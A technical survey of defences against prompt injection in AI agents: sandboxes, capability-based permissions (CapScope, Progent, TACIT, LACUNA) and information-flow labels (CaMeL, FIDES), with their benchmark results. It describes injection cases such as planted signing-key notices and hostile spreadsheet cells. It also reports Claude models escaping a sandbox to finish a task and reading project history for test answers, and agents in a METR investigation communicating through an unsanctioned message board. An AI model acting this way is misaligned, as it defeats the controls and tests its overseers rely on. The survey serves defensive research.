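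Claude Code's network filter is similarly limited because it allows or blocks traffic by domain name and doesn't inspect encrypted content, according to Anthropic's earlier guide. Approving a site where anyone can publish, such as github.com, may therefore give an attacker somewhere to receive data. The expenses script avoids this problem because it has no network access.

Other failures come from settings that turn the protection off. Codex has a full-access mode (alias `--yolo`) that removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. When a sandboxed command fails, the model can request a retry outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user, a second model or an existing rule then approves or rejects the request, or the command runs without approval.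 An administrator can disable these retries and make Claude Code stop when the sandbox is unavailable.

These exceptions exist because some common programming tools don't work inside the sandbox, but an attacker can try to exploit each one with injected text. Anthropic points out that a persuasive prompt or a tired user could lead to a command running outside Claude Code's sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a setting in a project's files, which a stranger might have written, could restore the retry for a user who had switched it off. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could authorise an exception. Anthropic later moved the model's loop outside because a fault in the virtual machine made the product unusable, but generated code still runs inside.

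Agents can also find routes that their operators didn't intend. Anthropic has seen Claude models, with no attacker involved, escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The evaluator METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

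Sandboxes still need repairs, but of a different kind. Anthropic could close the Cowork leak by narrowing one rule, and an administrator can remove the unsandboxed retry with one setting. By contrast, Stinner and Simek had to keep searching a changing language for routes they didn't know about. A sandbox's operator still has to choose its rules. That takes a minute for the expenses script, which needs a single file. A coding agent, however, may need to download packages, read documentation and publish its work, and an attacker who has influenced its code can use the same connections.

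## Permissions fixed before untrusted text is read

A sandbox usually gives everything inside it the same permissions for as long as it runs. If a coding agent needs to edit source files at one step, it can edit them at every other step, including just after it has read a stranger's instructions. A harness can be stricter, using theory that is about sixty years old. It can grant permissions for a single task, give each part of the agent only the permissions it needs, and settle as many of these permissions as possible before the model reads any untrusted text.

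### Capabilities and least privilege

In the 1960s computers began to run programs for many users at once, and operating systems had to stop those programs from interfering with each other. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn with introducing capabilities for this purpose in 1966. In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to one object, such as a section of memory, and records whether the computation may read it, write to it or run it as code. A program refers to an object by its position in the list ("entry 3"), so it cannot refer to an object that isn't listed.

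In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described a capability as an "unforgeable ticket". Whoever presents the ticket may use the object named on it. The usual alternative is an access control list, which is attached to the object and names the people who may use it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles that engineers still use. Under least privilege, every program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless a rule permits it, which amounts to preferring an allowlist to a denylist. They wanted protection mechanisms to be small enough for people to inspect line by line, because nobody notices an unwanted route to a file during normal use.

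MITRE's adding program violates the principle of least privilege. It only needs to add numbers, but any code that reaches its `eval` runs with all of the process's permissions.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Ambient authority can cause harm even when nobody injects any code. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

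Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX, and could give it the name of a file in which to put debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file in SYSX on which language features people used, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing file was also in SYSX.

1. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
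2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and agreed.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the company's billing records.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler is an example of a confused deputy, a program that has more permissions than its caller and is tricked into using them on the caller's behalf.

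Hardy considered having the compiler check the file name but found a problem with each version. Rejecting every name in another directory would stop customers from doing something useful. Rejecting names in SYSX would block people with a legitimate right to write there, and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Rejecting only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody gave the compiler its licence, so reading that code alone would not have revealed the flaw.

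He blamed the compiler's two sources of permission. It had the customer's permissions because the customer was running it, and its own licence for SYSX, but it had no way to specify which of the two the operating system should apply. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between them. This was soon too limited, because some applications needed more than two sources of permission and some permissions did not concern files.

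Capabilities remove the confusion by joining the permission to the choice of file:

| Output | Permission when programs use file names | Permission when programs use capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | The compiler's licence for all of SYSX | The compiler's own capability for the statistics file |
| Debugging output | The customer's permissions or the compiler's licence, whichever allows it | The capability that the customer supplied |

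The customer now gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so typing its name achieves nothing. The compiler doesn't need to check for sensitive files, because it writes debugging output using only the capability it received for that purpose.

### An agent as a confused deputy

An agent with all its user's powers is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose the harness of the expenses assistant can open any file that the accounts clerk can open. The model chooses the file, and a supplier's sentence may have influenced the choice. The operating system grants the request because it comes from the clerk's account, so a supplier with no account on the company's computers can make use of the clerk's access.

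*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes prompt injection against coding agents as a confused deputy problem, and the NCSC's David C likewise regards models as confusable deputies.

The agent is harder to repair than the compiler. Wherever the compiler wrote to a file, its programmers knew whether the output was statistics or debugging information, so they could choose the right capability. A model's output isn't a reliable guide to whether the clerk's request or the supplier's sentence led to an action. If the harness gave the model all of the clerk's capabilities, the supplier's sentence could still lead it to use the wrong one, so the harness has to withhold any that the task doesn't need.

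### How CapScope grants and checks permissions

CapScope, a system built by Bouras and colleagues at Peking University, fixes coding agents' permissions before they read untrusted text. It works with Pi, an open-source coding agent, and is meant for tasks that several agents share. An orchestrator plans the work and starts sub-agents, each with its own prompt, to carry out parts of it. For example, a runner might run the tests while a patcher edits the source code.

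In the paper's opening example, a developer asks for a fix to failing tests in a login module. An attacker has altered one of the project's test files so that running the tests prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the agent should put the new one in a certain source file. The new key belongs to the attacker, who could use it to forge logins. A denylist would probably miss this, because the request is for an ordinary edit to an ordinary source file. But the agent that reads the notice is the runner, which doesn't need to edit anything.

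In CapScope a capability is a pair

*c* = (*e*, φ),

where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test that answers true or false for the arguments of a request. If an agent asks to use tool *t* with arguments *a*, the capability covers the request when

eff(*t*) = *e* and φ(*a*) is true,

where eff(*t*) is the type of effect that the tool has.

For reading and writing, φ tests whether a file is inside a permitted folder. It first finds the file's true location, so it can reject a path that starts in the permitted folder but leads outside it. For shell commands, φ splits a compound command into its parts and requires each part either to begin with permitted words or to be a simple inspection command such as `ls`. Permission to run the test program `pytest` therefore doesn't extend to a second command attached to it. The shell check depends on parsing the command exactly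 as the shell will, which Claude Code's developers once got wrong.

CapScope has three rules for handling capabilities.

**Mint** grants the permissions before any agent reads the project. A language model receives the user's request and a list of the project's file names, and proposes the permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and turns it into a set of capabilities called the ceiling, *D*, which CapScope freezes for the rest of the session. The model receives no file contents at this stage, but Bouras and colleagues did not test what happens if an attacker hides instructions in the file names.

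**Derive** narrows them. When the orchestrator starts a sub-agent, it asks for certain capabilities on the sub-agent's behalf. The harness may add some that the sub-agent's role requires, then keeps only those that fit under the ceiling. A requested capability (*e*, φ′) fits if *D* contains some (*e*, φ) such that

for every *a*, if φ′(*a*) is true then φ(*a*) is true.

The new capability must have the same effect type as the old one and permit nothing the old one didn't. The harness drops any new capability that fails either condition.

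**Invoke** uses capabilities. Each agent has its own store of them, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. When an agent requests a tool, the harness checks that agent's store for a capability that covers the request. If it finds none, it refuses the request and tells the model why.

Every action that passes these checks therefore stays within the original permission limit. Injected text can change what an agent requests, but it can't raise that limit. In normal use, the harness can also prompt the user to approve one extra capability, which counts as a new grant.

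### A check for the expenses assistant

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to total the amounts column and save the result in a report. The assistant has two sub-agents, one to read the spreadsheet and one to save the total. Their generated code runs in a sandbox and can reach files only by calling the harness's `read` and `write` functions. CapScope might set these permissions:

```
ceiling:   read   expenses.csv
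           write  any file in reports/

reader:    read   expenses.csv
writer:    write  reports/november.txt
```

The writer's permission is within the ceiling because `november.txt` is in the `reports` folder. Suppose a supplier's sentence leads the reader to try to change the bank details in another file, `payments.csv`.

1. The reader's code calls `write` with the name `payments.csv` and the new details.
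2. The harness looks up the tool's effect type, which is "write".
3. It searches the reader's store and finds only a capability with the type "read".
4. It refuses the request, and `payments.csv` stays as it was.

If the orchestrator tried to give the reader permission to write to `payments.csv`, Derive would drop that permission, because the ceiling allows writing only in `reports`. But if the sentence made the reader report an inflated total, the writer would save it, because the writer has permission to save a number in `november.txt`.

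In CapScope, the model still refers to files by name, and the harness looks up whether the agent may use them. This means CapScope is not a capability system in Hardy's sense, and Bouras and colleagues don't describe it as one. It reduces the agent's powers but doesn't fully remove the confused deputy problem, because an agent with permission for a whole folder can still be tricked into changing the wrong file in it.

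### The CapScope trial

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a set of failing tests. One project calculated a date range that was off by one, and another applied a discount in the wrong case. In every run an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier tried to repair the bug without human help.

The researchers put an injected instruction in the project's README, in AGENTS.md (an instruction file the agent loads automatically), in a skill file (a reusable prompt), in a source code comment, or in the test output. The instruction was to do something plausible but unnecessary, such as running one of the project's own utilities or writing to a project file. Carrying it out left a marker on the disk, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's account to know whether it had followed the instruction.

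They compared CapScope with three other policies. One placed no restrictions on the agents. Another was a fixed denylist of familiar dangers, such as password files and commands that delete everything. The third was a task-wide policy, which a model drew up from the user's request before reading any injected text and which applied equally to all four agents. With three trials of each combination, this made

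4 policies × 5 projects × 5 places × 3 trials = 300 runs.

All the runs used one model, qwen3.5-flash.

| Policy | Injected action ran | Bug repaired | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Task-wide policy | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The denylist made almost no difference because it didn't cover the actions that the injected text requested. This is a slightly unfair test of denylists, since the researchers chose actions that look ordinary, and a denylist might have stopped cruder attacks. But an attacker can also choose ordinary-looking actions, so the result is a good reason not to rely on a denylist.

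The comparison with the task-wide policy is more informative. That policy also existed before any agent read the injected text, and it removed permissions the repair didn't need. But the repair required editing the source code, so the policy allowed all four agents to edit it. CapScope could give that permission to the patcher and withhold it from the runner.

CapScope didn't make the model better at recognising injections. The model requested the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the harness blocked it in all but three of those runs.

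All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Attacks placed there also succeeded most often under the task-wide policy, in 11 of 15 runs, compared with seven successes for the README and four for test output. Bouras and colleagues attribute CapScope's remaining failures to permissions that were too wide. Some sub-agents received access to more than their job required, such as a whole folder instead of one file. Injected text could also influence how the orchestrator described a sub-agent's job, and so lead the harness to grant the permission the attacker wanted.

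CapScope fixes the ceiling on permissions before any agent reads untrusted text, but the orchestrator divides those permissions among sub-agents afterwards, when it may already have read AGENTS.md. Fixing each sub-agent's permissions in advance as well would close this gap, but the orchestrator often can't know which file needs editing until it has looked at the project.

### Failed repairs and slow runs

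CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agents and the same number as the task-wide policy. Two of its seven failures happened because the ceiling left out permission to edit the source file. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit but had no permission to make it, and the orchestrator didn't pass the job to the patcher. In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session exceeded its time limit.

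The delay is a bigger drawback. On average, CapScope's runs took more than twice as long as unrestricted ones. Five runs that reached the 900-second limit pushed up the mean, though, and the median was 208 seconds. Checking a capability is quick, so much of the extra time probably went on repeated requests after refusals. In 27 of the 34 runs where the model requested the injected action, it did so more than once. A person watching the agent could have stopped it after the first attempt, but the researchers had switched off human approval to keep the runs comparable.

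Five small repairs and one model are also a narrow basis for judging the system. If the runs were independent, three successes in 75 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 11%. A large project would need more permissions, which would be harder to predict from a list of file names. The injected text stayed the same throughout each run, but a real attacker who knew about CapScope could target the agent with the most useful permissions.

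### Permitted actions that do harm

An attacker who influences the patcher can misuse its legitimate permission to edit source code. A comment in a source file might cause the patcher to weaken a password check in the same folder as the bug, and the capability would permit that edit as well as the repair.

CapScope also doesn't keep information secret. If an agent may read one file and write to another, it can copy data from the first to the second. CapScope also allows commands such as `grep` and `find` without checking where they search, so an agent can use them outside the folders it may read.

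A more basic problem is that permitted commands can run files that a stranger wrote. `pytest`, for example, runs the project's own Python code. In the opening example, the attacker could already change a file that `pytest` would run, so the attacker's code could have replaced the signing key directly, without persuading any model. The runner's lack of write permission would not have prevented this, because CapScope checks the request to run `pytest` but not what `pytest` then does. Permission to run a project's tests is close to permission to call `eval` on the project, so Bouras and colleagues still want a process sandbox around permitted commands.

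### Permissions that change during a task

Some tasks can't be given a complete set of permissions at the start. For example, if a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, the harness can't determine which permissions the list requires until the assistant has opened the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows permissions to change, but treats additions and removals differently.

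A Progent policy consists of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. When the assistant requests a tool, Progent applies any matching "forbid" rule before the "allow" rules, and blocks the request if no rule matches. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the assistant gathers more information. For Alice's to-do list, the initial policy allows only a search for her email.

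Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool requests that policy *P* allows. Progent accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that *P*′ allows nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, makes this comparison. Any other change needs approval.

If Alice's list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, the assistant needs permission to read those emails and post messages, and Progent requests approval. Once the assistant has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent can automatically limit messages to that recipient. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, no rule allows the assistant to follow it. The model that writes the policy might also follow the instruction and propose a new rule, but the solver would identify that rule as an expansion of permissions.

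Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some tool results contain injected instructions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

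In these main tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The mathematical guarantee against new permissions therefore gave no protection, and the low rates depended on how well the policy-writing model chose its rules. The initial policy alone had already cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. This is good evidence for fixing permissions early, since the initial policy accounted for most of the reduction and came from the user's request, which the attacker couldn't alter.

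When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check. However, Claude Code's users approved nearly every request, so they might not review expansions as carefully as the researchers did.

Progent's task-specific rules seem far more effective than the task-wide policy in the CapScope trial, which let through 33 of 75 attacks, but the difference probably has more to do with the attacks than the policies. Forwarding an inbox requires a tool that writing a summary doesn't, so a good policy can block that tool. Bouras and colleagues chose attack actions much closer to the ones a repair requires. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to choose the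 attacker's product from several valid options.

### Checking generated code before it runs

CapScope and Progent check requests one at a time, as the agent works. If an agent writes a whole program, a compiler can check every use of a capability before the program starts.

Odersky and colleagues built a system called TACIT that requires agents to write in the programming language Scala 3. Scala's compiler works out a type for each part of a program, such as "number" or "text", and rejects the program if the parts don't fit together. An experimental feature called capture checking adds capabilities to these types. For example, a function that takes text and writes it to a file *f* has a type that includes *f*. A function whose type includes no capabilities can calculate a result, but it can't write to a file, use the network or print anything.

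TACIT uses this to protect secrets that a program needs to work with. It puts the data in a wrapper called `Classified`, and a program can use the contents only by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` operation. For the expenses assistant, this might look like:

```
amounts.map(list => list.sum)                     // accepted
amounts.map(list => { email.send(list); list })   // rejected
```

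The function on the upper line only adds. The function on the lower line uses the `email` capability, so that capability appears in its type. Because `map` accepts only functions with no capabilities, the compiler rejects the program and no email leaves the company. The total on the upper line stays inside a wrapper. The clerk can see it on the screen, but the model that wrote the code receives only a row of asterisks.

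An ordinary sandbox can't make this distinction. If an assistant has permission to read the expenses and to contact a mail server, it can leak the expenses using only permitted actions. Odersky and colleagues point out that the data never crosses the sandbox's boundary in a forbidden way.

TACIT is a restriction inside a language, like `rexec` and vm2, so its users have reason to be wary. It has two advantages over them. The compiler tracks capabilities through every function and object, so nobody has to find and block each route by hand. Agents must also use a "safe mode" that removes features capable of hiding a capability from the compiler, including reflection, which lets a program look up its own functions while running. However, the compiler rejects some harmless programs. TACIT still depends on the compiler, its library and the software that runs the code, and it can't control an outside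 command once the program has started it. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend a sandbox as well.

TACIT was tested on a project containing secret keys and documents. Two models each faced 120 combinations of an ordinary task and an injection, plus 11 direct requests for the secrets. With the wrapper on, no secret appeared in any agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted all 120 injections and MiniMax M2.5 resisted all but three, so the wrapper had little room to improve the injection results. It mattered more for direct requests, where MiniMax revealed secrets in eight of 11 cases without it.

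Writing typed code had little effect on the agents' performance. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala than when making ordinary tool requests. On a set of real programming problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

### An eval that checks types

The same research group's next system deals directly with the function that caused the original problem. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, added an `eval` to Scala that checks a string of code against the surrounding program before running it. Their agents use it to fill gaps in a program:

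```
val total: Double = agent("add up the amounts")
```

When the program reaches this line, a model writes code for the gap. The compiler then checks that the code produces a `Double`, a number that can have a fractional part, and uses only the variables and functions available there. If `amounts` is available but no function for sending email is, code that tries to send email doesn't compile. The names the developer makes available are therefore the agent's permissions. As with TACIT, this restriction holds only in safe mode, because ordinary Scala has other ways to access the computer.

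The compiler accepts or rejects the code as a whole. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. It writes code that does the subtraction correctly but returns a sentence. Python's `exec` would change the balance before the mistake was detected. LACUNA runs none of the code, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again.

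Zhao and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks against LACUNA with two models. The attacks succeeded in eight of 1,898 trials, compared with one for TACIT. The comparison covers only protected systems, so it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the models. Zhao and colleagues attribute the successes to the permissions the developer grants, since the compiler doesn't block an attack that misuses a function the gap has access to, whether or not the task needs that function.

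LACUNA also made some agents less useful. On customer-service tasks, DeepSeek's V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool requests, a 14-point gap, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". On one set of tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the Scala written by a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

In the expenses example, LACUNA could stop a supplier's sentence from making the agent send an email or change the bank details, but not from making it add 10% to the supplier's own invoice, because the inflated total is still a `Double` and the code needs only `amounts` to produce it.

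## Tracking where each value came from

Suppose the clerk asks the expenses assistant to total the amounts column and email the result to the manager named in the sheet. If the clerk had typed the manager's address, a system like CapScope could allow email to that address only. But the address is in a cell, so nobody can write it into a permission beforehand, and a supplier who edits the cell can have the company's figures sent anywhere. The assistant would be using only its permissions to read the sheet and send email, and the harm would come from the supplier having chosen the recipient.

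To prevent this, the harness needs to track each value's provenance, a record of which sources it came from, and use it to decide where the value may go. Ordinary software can keep such a record by following each value through the code line by line. This method doesn't work through a language model, because any token in the prompt can affect any token in the output. Once a model has read the sheet, the harness has to treat everything the model writes as possibly influenced by the suppliers.

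### Two models instead of one

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) suggested splitting the work between two models. A planning model, which he called "privileged", receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The harness stores the text under names such as `$VAR1` and gives the planning model only the names.

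If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

1. The planning model asks for the email. The harness fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and reports only that name.
2. The planning model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The harness gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The planning model asks the harness to display `$VAR2`, and the harness puts the summary on the screen.

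If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the only model that reads it cannot delete anything. Willison allowed one exception to this separation. The harness may show the planning model an answer once ordinary code has checked that it is one of a fixed list of categories, because such an answer cannot contain text written by an attacker.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model undoes the protection. It also can't help if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the request.

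Two years later, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw. For the clerk's request, the planning model decides to total the column, find the manager's address and send an email. The quarantined model has to find the address, and a sentence written by a supplier could make it return the supplier's address instead. The email would then go to the supplier even though the plan was correct.

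### CaMeL's labels

DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, which keeps the two models and labels every value. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as the first credible defence he had seen that didn't simply add more AI.

The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which for the clerk might be:

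```
sheet   = read_sheet("expenses.csv")
total   = sum(sheet.amounts)
address = ask_quarantined("Find the manager's email address", sheet)
send_email(to=address, body=total)
```

CaMeL parses the program into a syntax tree and runs each part in its own interpreter instead of passing the text to `eval`, so it can keep a label for every variable. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that a label records a value's sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", although they describe data and are not permissions to act.

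Labels also have to combine when a program calculates one value from others. The usual rules appear in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft. If a program calculates *z* from *x* and *y*, then

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

A result counts as untrusted if any part of it came from an untrusted source. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read *x*, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read *y*, then only Ben and Carl may read a value *z* computed from both.

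Suppose the company has a policy that an email's recipient must come from the user or the company's own directory, and must be allowed to read what the email contains. The interpreter runs the clerk's program as follows:

1. It reads the sheet and labels `sheet` with its source, a file that suppliers can edit, and its permitted readers, who are the accounts staff and their manager.
2. It adds up the amounts. Because `total` comes from `sheet`, it gets the same label.
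3. The quarantined model reads the sheet and returns something in the form of an email address. The interpreter gives `address` the sheet's label too, whether or not the address is correct.
4. Before calling `send_email`, the interpreter checks the policy. The recipient came from a file that suppliers can edit, so it stops and asks the clerk to approve the address.

If the clerk had typed the address into the request, the third line would be unnecessary and `to` would be labelled as the user's own words. The email would then go out without a question, even though its body still came from the sheet.

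CaMeL's program is like a parameterised query, because both are complete before any outside data arrives. A cell can fill the variable `address`, as a customer's name fills a placeholder, but it can't add a fifth line to the program. However, a database usually only stores the value in a placeholder or compares it with other values, whereas `send_email` acts on the address it receives. The supplier's text can therefore do harm without becoming code, so CaMeL needs labels as well as a fixed program. A programmer can also test a query before anyone uses it, but a model writes a new program for each request.

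### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent, has 97 ordinary tasks, which are paired with attacks to make 629 combinations in the usual full test. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, by Tallam and Miller (2025) of the security company SentinelAI, reports that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in CaMeL's own evaluation. Two attacks succeeded in that evaluation, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* by Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026). The benchmark counted one of them as a success only because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word.

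Other researchers have confirmed CaMeL's security but not its usefulness. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when it wasn't under attack. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 30.9% task completion with GPT-4o-mini, against 59.8% for the same model with no defence. The tests used different models and software, so they don't establish a single score for CaMeL. The researchers were also comparing CaMeL with their own systems and had little reason to tune it.

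Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's policies account for much of the lost usefulness. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with the policies off and then on. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model and policies | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
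| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped a handful of attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. However, the benchmark understates the need for them. In 97 of the 144 banking combinations, the attack needs a tool that a program for the user's task would never call, so writing the program in advance is enough to defeat it. A determined attacker would concentrate on the other 47, where the program already calls the tool the attack needs and the attacker only has to change a value.

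CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured its token use on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, and its total cost was the highest of any defence in the comparison. Using a smaller, cheaper quarantined model may reduce this cost, since that model has the easier job.

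### False values and leaks

CaMeL can prevent a supplier from choosing where the total goes, but it can't detect a false amount in the sheet, because no label can show that a value is true.

The same limit explains the other successful attack in CaMeL's own evaluation. The user asks the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, which the attacker has replaced. CaMeL's designers considered such attacks out of scope. When Garby and colleagues tested their own system, Randori, the same case accounted for both of the successful attacks in 1,296 runs. A policy could forbid every payment whose details come from a file, but then the agent couldn't pay the genuine bill either.

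Information can also leak through a program's choices. Suppose a program emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is above a certain amount. Even if the email doesn't mention the balance, its arrival reveals something about it. CaMeL has a strict mode that labels whatever depends on such a condition. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that labels that follow only data, and not the program's choices, don't protect every program, so something like this mode is necessary.

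Even so, Garby and colleagues found gaps. CaMeL updates a variable's label when the program assigns it a new value. If a secret condition makes the program skip the assignment, the old value keeps its public label even though it now reveals something about the secret. They found a similar problem in how CaMeL tries again after a program fails. The retry loop is ordinary Python outside the labelled interpreter, and whether an attempt fails can depend on a secret, so many attempts could reveal the secret a little at a time.

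Randori, the system built by Garby and colleagues, closes these gaps by putting the whole agent inside a small language in which every step passes labels on. They proved, with the proof checker Lean, that secret inputs can't affect a program's public results, although someone could still learn something from whether the program finishes. Randori also debugs each program on invented data before running it on the real account, so a stranger's text can't reach the model through an error message. On the banking tasks, it completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Part of this advantage comes from letting the planning model mark certain untrusted values as acceptable in advance. Without that option, Randori's completed runs with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26.

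A label is also useful only while it stays attached, and Odersky and colleagues point out that it disappears once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. This matters when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The main agent got data from one agent and included it in a written request to the next. The receiving agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions, so untrusted text reached a planning model. The attack worked even though every agent followed its own rules.

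This is the same string joining that made SQL injection possible, and the fix is similar. In the researchers' new protocol, an agent sends its instructions through one channel and any outside data through another, with the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the new protocol. Agents completed fewer tasks with the protocol, although the drop was small for the strongest models.

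### When the next step depends on the data

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program before the sheet is opened. Untrusted data can decide which branch of an `if` runs, but it can't add a branch. This works for the clerk's request, but not for a request to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email. The restricted Python also has no recursion and doesn't let the planning model define its own functions, so some programs are hard to write even when the steps are known.

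A capable model may find a way around the first restriction. Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL, with its policies turned off, a task that involved following the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool and let the file's text choose among them. The loop was in effect a small `eval` for English, and one attack succeeded this way against each of the two models. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the design to agents that operate a computer's screen, states that the quarantined model must not control any part of the sequence of actions, a condition that this program broke.

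FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, handles these tasks more flexibly. Its planning model works one step at a time, without having to write a complete program first. The harness hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing it would add an untrusted or more secret source to the conversation. The planning model can still inspect a hidden variable, but the harness then labels the whole conversation as untrusted and refuses later actions that require a trusted one.

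FIDES can also reveal a small part of the data. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting:

1. The harness stores the emails in variables.
2. The quarantined model answers the question "Does any of these request a meeting?", and the harness forces the answer to be yes or no.
3. The planning model sees the answer. If it is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the date and the people invited.
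4. The harness passes those details directly to the calendar tool.

FIDES records the type of each answer in its label. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text can carry any amount. A company can then let yes-or-no answers, but not free text, influence an important action. An attacker could still cause an unwanted meeting, and a program that asks many yes-or-no questions lets more information through.

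On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks genuinely succeeded against an ordinary agent. None did against FIDES with its policies on, but it also completed fewer tasks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

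The middle row is the fairest comparison, because those policies also stopped every attack. Hiding variables recovered many of the lost tasks, except in the travel accounts, where most actions were already allowed and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. The stronger model o1 raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. The policies did the most harm in banking and messaging, partly because more than 40% of the tasks there have steps that depend on the data. Costa and colleagues left the restricted yes-or-no answers out of this test, so it doesn't show how many of those tasks those answers would recover.

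FIDES is not designed to stop leaks through a program's choices. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but rejected it because, under it, an agent that had read anything secret could not use most tools that outsiders can observe.

### Writing the policies and approving the exceptions

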